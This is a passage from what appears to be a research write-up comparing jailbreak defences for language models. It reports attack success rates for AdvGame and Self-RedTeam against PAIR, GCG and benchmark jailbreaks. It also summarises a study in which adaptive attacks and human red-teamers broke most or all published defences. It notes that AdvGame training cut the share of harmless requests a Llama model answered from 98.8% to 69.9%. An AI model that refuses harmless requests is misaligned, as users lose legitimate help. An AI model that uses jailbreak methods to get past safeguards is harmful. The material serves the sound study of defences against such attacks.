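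The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two rows use fixed sets of jailbreaks, and the others use attacks run directly on each model.

| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Suffix (GCG) | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame does much better against readable attacks but no better against nonsense suffixes, which its attacker never produces. With AdvGame, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that a Llama model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

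Different objectives explain only part of the gain. The AdvGame variant closest to Self-RedTeam uses separate models and different rewards, but its judge gives numerical scores. Attacks on this variant succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak. In the full version, the judge compares pairs of replies, and attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on WildJailbreak. That rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored each reply separately, to 49.5% when text was generated without averaging the weights over recent updates, and to only 16.6% when the attacker was stopped from improving. A stronger training attacker therefore helped, but less than a reliable judge and stable training.

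### Results under adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, using large amounts of computation and attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Three of the defences had trained models on examples of attacks, and all three failed almost completely.

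Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks unreliable for text and generally recommend searches that work directly with words. In a competition with over 500 participants, people broke every defence they tested. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The strength of an attack on text therefore depends on ingenuity as well as computation, and there is no standard test for text equivalent to AutoAttack for images.

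Nasr and colleagues write that meaningful robustness has come only from optimising attacks inside the training loop, and that it holds only against the kinds of attack used there. Their evidence for this claim comes from image classifiers. The twelve defences they tested did not include CAT, latent adversarial training, MixAT or either of the co-training methods. AdvGame's tests ran PAIR and GCG at their default settings, which Nasr and colleagues consider too weak a test.
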